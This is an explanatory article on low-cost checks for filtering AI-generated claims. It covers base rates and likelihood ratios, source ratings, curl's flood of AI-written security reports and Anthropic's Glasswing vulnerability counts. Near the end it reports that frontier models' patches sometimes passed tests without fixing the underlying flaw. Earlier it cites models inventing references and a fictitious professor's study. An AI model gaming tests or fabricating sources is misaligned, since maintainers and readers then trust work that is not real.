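# Cheap credibility checks for filtering AI-generated claims at scale

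## What a credibility check is and how to tell whether it works

A credibility check is a quick test, requiring little effort, that gives some evidence about whether a claim is true but doesn't settle the question. It can test the claim itself or whoever made it. Examples include looking up a website on a list of unreliable publishers and searching for the title of a cited paper to see whether the paper exists. Editors and careful readers have always used such checks, but they matter more now because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce claims far faster than people can verify them, and refuting a claim takes much more work than making one. Anyone who receives claims in such numbers, from a journal editor to the operator of a program that collects web pages, has to accept some, reject others and send the rest for closer review.

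A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, such as "The bridge opened in 1932." One article may contain dozens of claims. A verdict on a whole site gives only a hint about any one of its claims, because a careful newspaper prints some false claims and a sloppy blog prints many true ones.

These checks use what researchers call credibility signals. *Technological Approaches to Improving Credibility Assessment on the Web* (2018), by the Credible Web Community Group at the W3C, the web standards organisation, defines a signal as "a small unit of information used in making a credibility assessment", such as a feature of the text, its metadata, or a fact about the person who posted it. In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 research papers and describe a common division between signals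 in the content, such as emotional appeals, and signals in the context, such as the reputation of the web domain or the number of shares. They also note that content can lack credibility without being false, which matters for anyone building a filter.

### Why people judge the speaker as well as the message

People relied on signals long before the web. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) note that people learn most of what they know from others, whose interests rarely match their own exactly. Listeners therefore need to avoid being misled without losing the benefits of communication. The paper proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which it calls epistemic vigilance, for managing this risk. Vigilance is compatible with trust, just as people can walk through a crowded street without fear of collision because everyone pays some attention to everyone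 else.

People direct some of this vigilance at the source. A reliable informant has to be competent (she knows the truth) and benevolent (she means to share it), and both depend on the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints, for example, but not when she is trying to sell one. Judging each case takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows how quickly people form the impression, but not that it is right. Research on lie detection gives reason to doubt that it is, because people are poor at spotting liars from their behaviour, even when the liars are three years old.

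Listeners are also vigilant about content. They compare a new claim with what they already believe, but only with the few beliefs that come to mind while understanding it. Sperber and colleagues call this assessment imperfect but cost-effective, a description that would also fit every check discussed below.

They are more pessimistic about whole populations. Someone who meets an unfamiliar source can usually judge it only by its reputation, and many reputations spread only because they are already widespread. A thousand people repeating a claim add no evidence if they all got it from the same place. Institutions such as professional certification, peer review and courts do some of the vetting that individuals can't. The paper includes Google's ranking of web pages among them, because the ranking treats each link to a page as an implicit judgement of the page's worth. The evolutionary side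 of the theory is partly speculative, as its proponents acknowledge, and a filter builder doesn't need it. The useful observation is that an easy-to-check cue helps only where something ties the cue to the truth.

### When the speaker is a language model

A human speaker's confidence carries some information about whether a claim is correct, largely because being confidently wrong too often damages the speaker's reputation. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that this does not hold for language models. A model stakes no reputation on a particular claim and has no interests that a reader could weigh, and developers train it towards output that readers like, so its prose is fluent and assured whether or not the content is correct. Citations help somewhat, but an invented reference looks exactly like a real one, which makes citations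 "further content to be checked rather than credentials to be trusted".

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the epistemic vigilance paper, has since objected that people are rather hard to fool. Kubsch accepts this when the speaker is human, because giving off the cues that listeners rely on takes effort or carries risk, but denies that it holds when the speaker is a model. The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical so far. Kubsch notes that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured disposition in the cases that matter most, where the AI is confidently wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that models present false information with unwarranted confidence but no intent to deceive, so a reader who looks for a motive will not find one.

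Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that the humans who take up a model's output are accountable for it, and that more capable models would not change this. Checks on the source therefore keep some of their value when a newspaper or a university publishes AI-assisted text under its own name, because the publisher still has something to lose. They are much less useful when a chatbot's answer comes without a publisher's name on it. A model does have a track record, since testers can measure its error rate, but that rate is an average over many answers and is little help in judging a particular one.

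### Four things a filter may aim at

Judging whether a check works requires first specifying what it should catch. Filters for AI-generated material tend to fail to distinguish between AI-written text, false claims, claims that their cited sources do not support, and claims that are not worth anyone's time.

AI authorship and falsehood can easily occur separately. *CrisisFake* (2026), which deals with social media posts during disasters, gives three examples: a person can post a false rumour, an AI system can restate an official warning accurately, and a real victim may use a language model to translate a plea for help. A filter that removed all machine-written posts would drop the warning and the plea but keep the rumour.

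People can also be better at judging whether a text is true than whether AI wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants rated news fragments on separate sliders for origin (machine or human) and authenticity (fake or legitimate). They did no better than chance on origin, although only about 2% of the fragments had human authors, so the comparison rests on few human texts. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of truthful AI-written text 44.6% of the time and of fabricated AI-written text 58.6% of the time. They correctly judged whether the content was true 65.8% and 75.1% of the time, respectively, so a reader worried about falsehood does better to judge the content than to guess its origin. The texts came from GPT-4o and its contemporaries or older models, and there is little reason to think that newer models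 are easier to spot.

Lack of support is a separate fault. An article can cite a real clinical trial for something the trial never measured, even if the claim happens to be true. An article can also accurately repeat an error from its source. Comparing claims with the cited sources catches the first problem but not the second.

Another problem is material that wastes the reader's time, popularly called "slop". *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) describes it as generic, low-quality content that appears to come from AI, and observes that people see slop in text that no AI wrote and don't see it in plenty of text that AI did write. Slop is an expensive problem for software companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that the important question about such a report is whether the flaw is real. Detectors of AI writing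 do badly here because honest human reports follow rigid templates, which make their prose predictable, and many detectors treat predictable prose as a sign of AI.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Once the target fault is chosen, every item is either bad (it has the fault) or good, and the check either flags it or passes it. A tester can count the items in each of the four possible combinations.

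| | Item is bad | Item is good |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | *a* (caught) | *b* (false alarm) |
| Check passes it | *c* (missed) | *d* (rightly passed) |

Five quantities follow from the four counts:

- Base rate = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of bad items in the stream before any check.
- Sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of bad items that the check flags.
- False positive rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of good items that the check flags by mistake.
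- Precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of flagged items that really are bad.
- Likelihood ratio = sensitivity / false positive rate.

The likelihood ratio comes from medicine. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines it as how many times more likely a given test result is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. A flag with a ratio of 1 carries no information. The ratio is convenient because updating a probability with it takes only a short calculation, which *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) sets out for eye doctors: converting the starting probability to odds, multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability.

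A check with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is bad by 9. If 1% of claims in the stream are bad, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. If 30% are bad, a flag raises the odds from 30:70 to 270:70, a probability of about 79%.

| Out of 1,000 claims | 1% of the stream is bad | 30% of the stream is bad |
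|---|---|---|
| Bad claims flagged | 9 of 10 | 270 of 300 |
| Good claims flagged | 99 of 990 | 70 of 700 |
| Precision (chance that a flagged claim is bad) | 9 / 108 = 8% | 270 / 340 = 79% |
| Bad claims among those passed | 1 of 892 | 30 of 660 |

The check is identical in both columns. Deleting every flagged claim from the cleaner stream would remove eleven good claims for each bad one. The bottom row shows that a claim that passes is almost certainly good in the cleaner stream, while about one in 22 passed claims in the dirtier stream is still bad.

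Schnell (2026) gives a similar example in *Who Wrote This?*, using a detector of AI-written essays with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. A flag is correct about 16% of the time if 1% of the essays are AI-written, and 95% of the time if half are. Schnell also warns against reading a result such as "98% AI-generated" as the probability that an essay is AI-written. The figure may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of the share of AI-like sentences, and even a true probability would depend on the base rate the maker assumed.

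Overall accuracy, which advertisements often quote, is misleading when bad claims are rare. If 1% of claims are bad, a check that never flags anything is 99% accurate. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that when a flag amounts to accusing a writer, the deciding factor is a detector's performance at a low false positive rate, and that detectors differ dramatically on this. A check that catches only half the bad claims but flags just 0.5% of the good ones has a likelihood ratio of 100. Among 1,000 claims, ten of them bad, it would catch five and raise about five false alarms, while the check in the table above would catch nine and raise 99.

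A check that detects one thing perfectly can be a weak test for another. Suppose a detector identifies AI writing without error, in a stream where AI wrote 60% of the false claims and 40% of the true ones. As a test for falsehood, the detector has 60% sensitivity, a 40% false positive rate and a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 30% of the claims in the stream are false, a flagged claim has a 39% chance of being false.

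The sensitivity and false positive rate of a check on text can change with the text being checked. Textbooks generally treat both as fixed properties of a test, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them stable while precision moves with the base rate. Schnell, however, contrasts two studies of AI-text detectors. In one, seven public detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. In the other, detectors built for a single standardised exam separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no bias against non-native writers. Both results can be right, since the writers, the essays and the detectors all differed. A published error rate therefore applies to the stream of text it was measured on, and has to be measured again for a new one.

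That measurement is slow to make. Testers have to draw a random sample of claims, establish by hand which are bad, and then run the check on the sample. If they verify only the flagged claims, they can calculate the precision but not how many bad claims the check missed. Sensitivity is harder to measure when bad claims are rare. At a 1% base rate, 1,000 verified claims contain about ten bad ones, and a check that catches nine of those ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to above 99%. Testers often use a collection that is half bad by design instead. This is a reasonable way to estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate if the items resemble the real stream, but it greatly overstates the precision the check would have on a stream where bad items are rare.

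### The four families of check

Existing tools show many signals side by side. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the Verification Assistant, part of a browser plug-in with more than 140,000 users. Given a web address, the assistant looks up the site on lists of unreliable domains, searches for earlier fact-checks of the same claims, and runs classifiers for features such as subjectivity, persuasion techniques and machine-generated text. The classifiers' performance varies widely. On F1, a standard score that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, the classifier for subjective sentences scored between 0.74 and 0.87 depending on the language, while the one for persuasion techniques averaged 0.24 across techniques. A reader who weighted every signal equally would often go wrong.

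The checks that matter most for AI-generated claims fall into four families, which look at the source, the citations, the style or the model's own confidence. In 2018, the W3C Credible Web Community Group's list of strategies included asking about the provider's reputation, corroborating the content elsewhere and inspecting the content itself, which correspond to the first three families. It included nothing like the fourth, presumably because the group assumed that a person had written the page. The group also graded tools by the effort they require for each item, from no action, through a glance, to hours spent on a full fact-check. The estimates of effort and computing below are rough placements on a similar scale, not measurements.

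| Family | Question | Rough cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Is this publisher or author usually reliable? | Close to nothing once a list of ratings exists |
| Citation | Does the cited work exist, and does it support the claim? | Seconds to look up the work; minutes for a person to read the passage |
| Style | Does the wording look like machine writing or filler? | Close to nothing for software; a glance for a reader |
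| Model confidence | How sure is the model, and does it give the same answer when asked again? | Close to nothing to read off a probability; several extra model runs to compare repeated answers |

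## What it costs to make a claim and what it costs to refute it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting "bullshit" takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had just watched Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a television talk show. The line became popular in 2014 and is now known as Brandolini's law, but it is an adage. Brandolini didn't measure the effort on either side, so the factor of ten has no data behind it.

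The law fits the cases people remember better than it fits false claims in general. Most false claims convince nobody and don't need refuting. The ones that do need refuting have caught on, often because they suited what people already believed or because somebody paid to promote them, which also makes them hard to dislodge. The law also has clear counterexamples, since a mathematician can often dismiss a bad proof of a famous conjecture in minutes, even if its writer spent years on it.

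Showing that a claim is false also tends to take far more work than showing that nobody has given good evidence for it. If a small survey finds that attractive parents have more daughters, proving that they don't would take an enormous sample, because any real difference would be tiny. But a statistician can quickly show that the survey was too small to detect such a difference. A filter can usually rely on the easier check, since it can hold back a claim without proving it false.

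### Where the effort goes

For the misinformation experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT invent arguments for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. One argument cited research by a Professor Michael Roberts, presented at an International Conference on Economics and Innovation, which found that tax incentives for technology startups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The research, the conference and the figure were all made up. ChatGPT can write such a claim in a second or two, but refuting it takes much more work.

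| Step | For the Roberts claim | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the claim | Pick the checkable statements out of the article | Much cheaper; a model can list them in seconds |
| Retrieving evidence | Search for the professor, the conference and the 30% figure | Cheaper if the evidence is public and online |
| Judging | Decide whether finding nothing means that there is nothing | Somewhat cheaper, but the model's verdict may be wrong |
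| Explaining | Write a correction that a reader can follow | Cheaper to draft; a person still has to stand behind it |
| Reaching people | Get the correction to those who read the article | Hardly anything |

The entries in the last column are judgements, since nobody seems to have timed all five steps with and without AI. Finding claims and drafting explanations are language tasks that language models do well. Searching is harder to judge, because a search for a real paper ends when the paper turns up, while a search for Professor Roberts has no clear end and involves ruling out many real people with that name.

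The savings in effort are most doubtful for judging whether evidence supports a claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that when research agents (AI programs that search the literature and write a report within minutes) produce a report, a careful reader's main effort goes into tracing which passage supports which sentence and what evidence the agent ignored. Many search tools rank documents by similarity of subject, so a search for evidence that a treatment relieves a symptom returns papers that mention both, whether they found a benefit, found none or studied something else. Someone still has to read the passage. Rasheed and colleagues want developers to measure this "audit effort" and keep it low, but theirs is a position paper that relies more on argument than on timing readers.

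### The curl project's security reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has published unusually detailed figures on the security reports that outsiders send in. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). By mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them.

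According to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, about 20% of the year's submissions were AI slop. Only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, down from what Stenberg recalled as more than 15% in earlier years. That leaves a large share of invalid reports that nobody could confidently call AI-written. Stenberg called some of these "human slop" and suspected that AI had a hand in many of them.

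Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 15% of reports are valid, the team handles about seven for every real flaw, which takes 10 to 80 person-hours. At 5%, it handles twenty, which takes 30 to 240 person-hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but the others don't, and some may have three hours a week for it. Eight reports came in during one week that July.

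The project tried several cheap defences. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, describes three of them:

- A submission form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
- Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.
- Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

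HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation score after a bad report, which matters little to someone with a new account. Stenberg also considered a refundable fee, which would have shifted some of the burden back to the reporter, but thought it hostile for an open project. The curl project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

The slop then stopped, though the end of the bounty may not be the main reason. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to March, when the project returned to HackerOne after a period of taking reports on GitHub. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities went back to 15–16%, and many more of the other reports described a real bug. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. In an informal poll, people from more than twenty other projects said they saw the same trend, which suggests that better models did more than anything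 curl changed. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the team had more work.

### How often readers check

A security team has to look at every report, but most people reading a chatbot's answer don't have to check it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the largest count so far of how they respond. It covers 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, drawn from ShareChat, a set of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the users' replies.

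In about three quarters of the pairs (368,644), the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the model had labelled as questioning or disputing, and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels. Biswas and Lin did not measure how many such replies the model missed.

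The answers gave users little to check. In 31.9% of the qualifying pairs, the answer appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but in only 1.33% did it contain a written-out web address. Software identified these appeals by matching phrases, and in a small audit only 67% of its matches were right. Correcting for this would lower the share to about 21%, still about sixteen times the share with an address. There was almost no correlation between appealing to authority and including an address.

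The 1.33% figure comes from saved records, which may contain less than users saw on screen. For Perplexity, a search service built around showing its sources, only 0.5% of the saved answers contain a web address. Of the Perplexity answers that seemed to cite something, 39.8% had no source preserved.

The true rate at which people verify what a chatbot tells them could be higher or lower than 28.7%, because the logs hold only what users typed into the conversation. Someone who opened another tab, found that the answer was right and went on to the next question counts as having accepted it without a check. Someone who found that it was wrong and never came back isn't in the data, because the study leaves out answers that got no reply. Other errors could make the figure too high. A user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the system that made the claim, which may repeat its mistake, and a user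 who disputes an answer may be the one who is wrong.

In the records, questioning is concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because people quickly notice when code is broken. A publisher who relies on readers to catch mistakes will get uneven checking.

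### Warning readers beforehand and correcting them afterwards

If most readers won't check claims, a publisher might hope that a general warning about AI would partly make up for that. A warning takes little effort because the same text can be used for every article. Spearing and colleagues tested general warnings in two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults.

In the first, 603 people were randomly assigned to six groups. Five groups read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics that ChatGPT had written, with a byline naming either a human author or ChatGPT. The sixth read an article about a retiring radio host. Some readers who saw the ChatGPT byline also got one of three extra texts: a passage beforehand praising AI's reliability, a passage beforehand explaining how AI systems pick up biases and make things up, or, afterwards, ChatGPT's own notice ("ChatGPT can make mistakes.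 Check important info."). After a one-minute word puzzle, all participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics on a scale from 0 to 10.

The one-sided article shifted people's views, and the byline made no significant difference. The critical passage lowered people's trust in AI in general, but neither it nor the notice lowered their agreement with the article.

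The second experiment, with 620 people, used the article with the invented Professor Roberts and a longer, 301-word warning. It also added a 77-word debunking after the article, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Spearing and colleagues report the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

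The warning reduced agreement with the article by *d* = 0.25, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and the debunking reduced it by a significant *d* = 0.36 (*p* = 0.008). Agreement fell most among people who got both, by a *d* of about 0.65 as calculated from the test statistic. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had never seen the arguments.

The direct comparison between debunking and warnings was not significant either (*p* = 0.41), so the experiment does not show that debunking works better. A warning may help a little, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The debunking was brief and did not address every false argument. Spearing and colleagues cite an earlier review of many studies in which corrections had a much larger average effect, 0.82.

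Debunking clearly takes more work than a warning, while the difference in their effects is less clear. A publisher can write one warning and attach it to everything. For a debunking, somebody has to establish that a particular article is misleading and explain why, then do the same for the next article. In the experiment, every reader in the debunking group saw the correction within minutes. Outside a laboratory many would never see it, so the measured effect of debunking is closer to a best case.

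### Claims that come with a cheap test

The gap narrows when a claim comes with a way to check it, such as a reference to a published work. A model can invent a reference in about a second, and a program can look it up in seconds because it includes the title, journal and year to search for. The sentence about Professor Roberts gives a searcher much less to go on. A failed search proves little by itself, since no index holds every book and journal, but it is then up to the writer to produce the work, which is easy if it exists.

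Formal proofs in mathematics go further, putting almost all the effort on whoever makes the claim. The writer, human or AI, sets out the proof in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing it sounds. A proof that took years to find may take a computer minutes to check.

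For example, in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the million-dollar Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that, under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A computer has checked a formal version of it. Without one, specialists might have needed months to go through the proof. An argument followed over who deserved credit for the method, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

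A person still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the announcement, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. In this case "under a smooth outside force" is part of the theorem, and leaving it out changes the claim. Checking the statement takes expertise, but far less time than reading the proof would.

A program can derive very few claims from axioms. It cannot derive when a bridge opened or whether a drug works. Claims about software flaws are easier to check by machine than most, because the person reporting a flaw can supply a reproducer, a small piece of code that anyone can run to trigger it. Writing a reproducer used to be difficult, but Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from late 2026 that with AI it now takes a prompt or two. AI has therefore made these claims easier to verify as well as easier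 to make.

### When the claims are true and there are too many of them

curl's maintainers nevertheless became busier than ever. In May 2026 they were getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. One Thursday that month brought 18 within 24 hours, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, told the project's followers, as many as used to arrive in two months. A bogus report is finished once somebody has shown that it is bogus. For a genuine one, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, lists what remains after confirming it: assessing how serious it is, writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared, publishing an advisory, and keeping the reporter and the rest of the team informed throughout. Even if reports took no longer than in 2025, seven a week would cost between 10 and 84 person-hours.

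In July the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers went back to reviewing code and adding features, and paying customers, who kept their support, did not complain. Stenberg expected some of the reports held back during the pause to arrive in August.

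Since 26 October the project has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. Attackers, however, can also see minor flaws earlier.

Anthropic has met the same limit while producing claims. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects, which stood at 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. This human review is what Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". Anthropic had passed 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225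 of them without an independent check, and maintainers had patched 629.

| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws still tripled. Patches lag behind reports, so some of the unpatched flaws were only recently reported. The two dates also aren't perfectly comparable, because the November update stopped counting many duplicate reports and some that the company had withdrawn, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

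The security company VulnCheck judges the record more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In Anthropic's list of individual findings, it counted only 217 marked as fixed, against 1,654 duplicates. Those 217 are 0.6% of all 37,966 candidates, but that comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's and found part of the criticism justified and part based on a misreading. Cornelißen also noted that the public numbers leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

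How accurate the reports are depends on which claim is tested. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. The maintainers agreed that five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Thus 41 of the 45 reports correctly identified something wrong, but only five correctly identified something an attacker could exploit. That second number is low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

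A model's severity labels don't help maintainers much in deciding what to read first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Checking only whether a report is genuine would pass nearly all of these findings and save the maintainers very little time. They also need a check on importance that is better than the model's own rating.

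Having AI write the patches as well would relieve the maintainers, but it isn't yet reliable. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious vulnerabilities to fix under varying instructions. They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without otherwise changing the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. Some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, which is particularly harmful because a maintainer who trusts the tests will believe the problem is gone. Newer models have come out since, but Stenberg's experience in November was similar. A few of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

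## Rating the source

The easiest way to check a claim is to look at who published it instead of the claim itself. Looking up a web address in a list of rated sites takes a fraction of a second, and one entry covers everything the site publishes. People still have to do the slow work of judging, but only once per site instead of once per claim.

### How raters score a site

A domain rating is a score for a website's general reliability. The best-known ones for news come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists and editors judge each site against nine criteria. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, each criterion carries a different weight, and the points add up to 100. Some criteria concern content, such as whether the site publishes false material and corrects its errors. Others concern disclosure, so a site can lose points without publishing anything false.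 Microsoft, which shows the ratings to students, lists among these whether a site reveals its owners and funders, labels its advertising and gives information about its writers.

NewsGuard used to show scores below 60 in red and the rest in green. Its *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the score itself instead. Many researchers still split sites at 60, which puts sites scoring 59 and 61 in opposite categories. Scales can also run in opposite directions. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses NewsGuard's scores, where high is good, alongside a 10-point scale from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, where 7 or more means poor factual reporting. A filter that read both scales in the same direction would let in the worst sites.

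### Combining six sets of ratings

Several organisations rate news sites, and each has its own criteria, so a filter builder has to choose among them. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, tested how much the choice matters by comparing six sets:

- NewsGuard, with 8,178 sites
- a set that Lasser and others had merged from existing lists of problematic sites, with 4,767
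- Media Bias/Fact Check, with 3,216
- the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites
- Ad Fontes Media, which has left-, right- and centre-leaning analysts rate articles, with 283
- ratings by eight professional fact-checkers, with 60

Lin and colleagues rescaled every set to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and calculated the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 1 means two sets line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters broadly agreed on which sites were better.

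Some of that agreement comes from shared material. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low, and the merged set draws on lists from other media and fact-checking organisations. The comparison shows that experts using different criteria tend to rank outlets in a similar order, but it can't show that they are right because it didn't measure how many false claims any of the sites published.

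Lin and colleagues combined sets of ratings into one score for each of 11,520 sites. Where a set had no rating for a site, a program predicted it from the existing ratings, after learning how the sets relate to each other. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of the sets that captures as much as possible of the differences between sites. That mix, which captured 68% of the differences, became the combined score. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that include them.

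| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers | Iffy index | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | unrated | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

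The combined score smooths out oddities like the fact-checkers' 0.03 for Common Dreams, a left-wing site that Media Bias/Fact Check put at 0.75. However, much of the score is based on predicted ratings. The fact-checkers rated 60 of the 11,520 sites, so a program predicted over 99% of their ratings. Lin and colleagues also produced several filled-in versions of the data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most, which probably makes the completed ratings look a little more consistent than they are. This doesn't affect the correlations of 0.32 to 0.86, which use only the original ratings.

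A cut-off chosen for one set of ratings doesn't carry over to another, so anyone who switches sets has to choose a new one. Of the sites that the fact-checkers rated, 80% scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of those that Ad Fontes Media rated. This is partly because the fact-checkers' 60 sites included 18 that produce fake news and 22 that are highly partisan.

### Leaving the page

A reader on an unfamiliar site can do a quick version of the raters' work through lateral reading, which means leaving the page, usually by opening new browser tabs, to find out what others say about the site before spending time on its contents. They might search for the organisation's name, see who funds it and check whether established outlets have written about it. This takes a minute or two, far longer than a list lookup but far less time than verifying an article.

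The term comes from Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University, who watched professional fact-checkers, historians and Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers left the page quickly. Most of the historians and students stayed on it, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. In a later study of 499 high-school students in one district, Wineburg and colleagues tested whether schools could teach the habit. Students who had six 50-minute lessons in their government classes improved significantly more at judging online sources than a matched group who had none. Improvement on a test doesn't show how often students check sources unprompted.

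Judging a site only from its own pages can work very badly. In an experiment reported in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), 50 people in Rome judged Italian news sites by reading the homepage and up to two articles. On the 27 sites reported in the main comparison, their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. They cared about professional writing and manipulative language, and rarely chose to look at who owned the site. No group searched elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show how much lateral reading would have helped.

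Lateral reading depends on other people having written honestly about the site. It turns up little about a week-old site, and someone can plant favourable pages for searchers to find.

### Language models as raters

Rating sources by hand is slow, so researchers have tried asking language models to do it. Loru and colleagues started with 7,715 English-language news sites, about half of which NewsGuard rated unreliable. After dropping sites that were offline, blocked automated downloads or opened only from certain regions, they had 2,286 left, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each site reliable or unreliable based on the text of its homepage.

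The models caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable sites, with GPT-4o mini wrongly flagging 32% of them and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Even if GPT-4o mini caught 97% of unreliable sites, its likelihood ratio would be only about 3. If one site in ten were unreliable, about three-quarters of the sites it flagged would be reliable.

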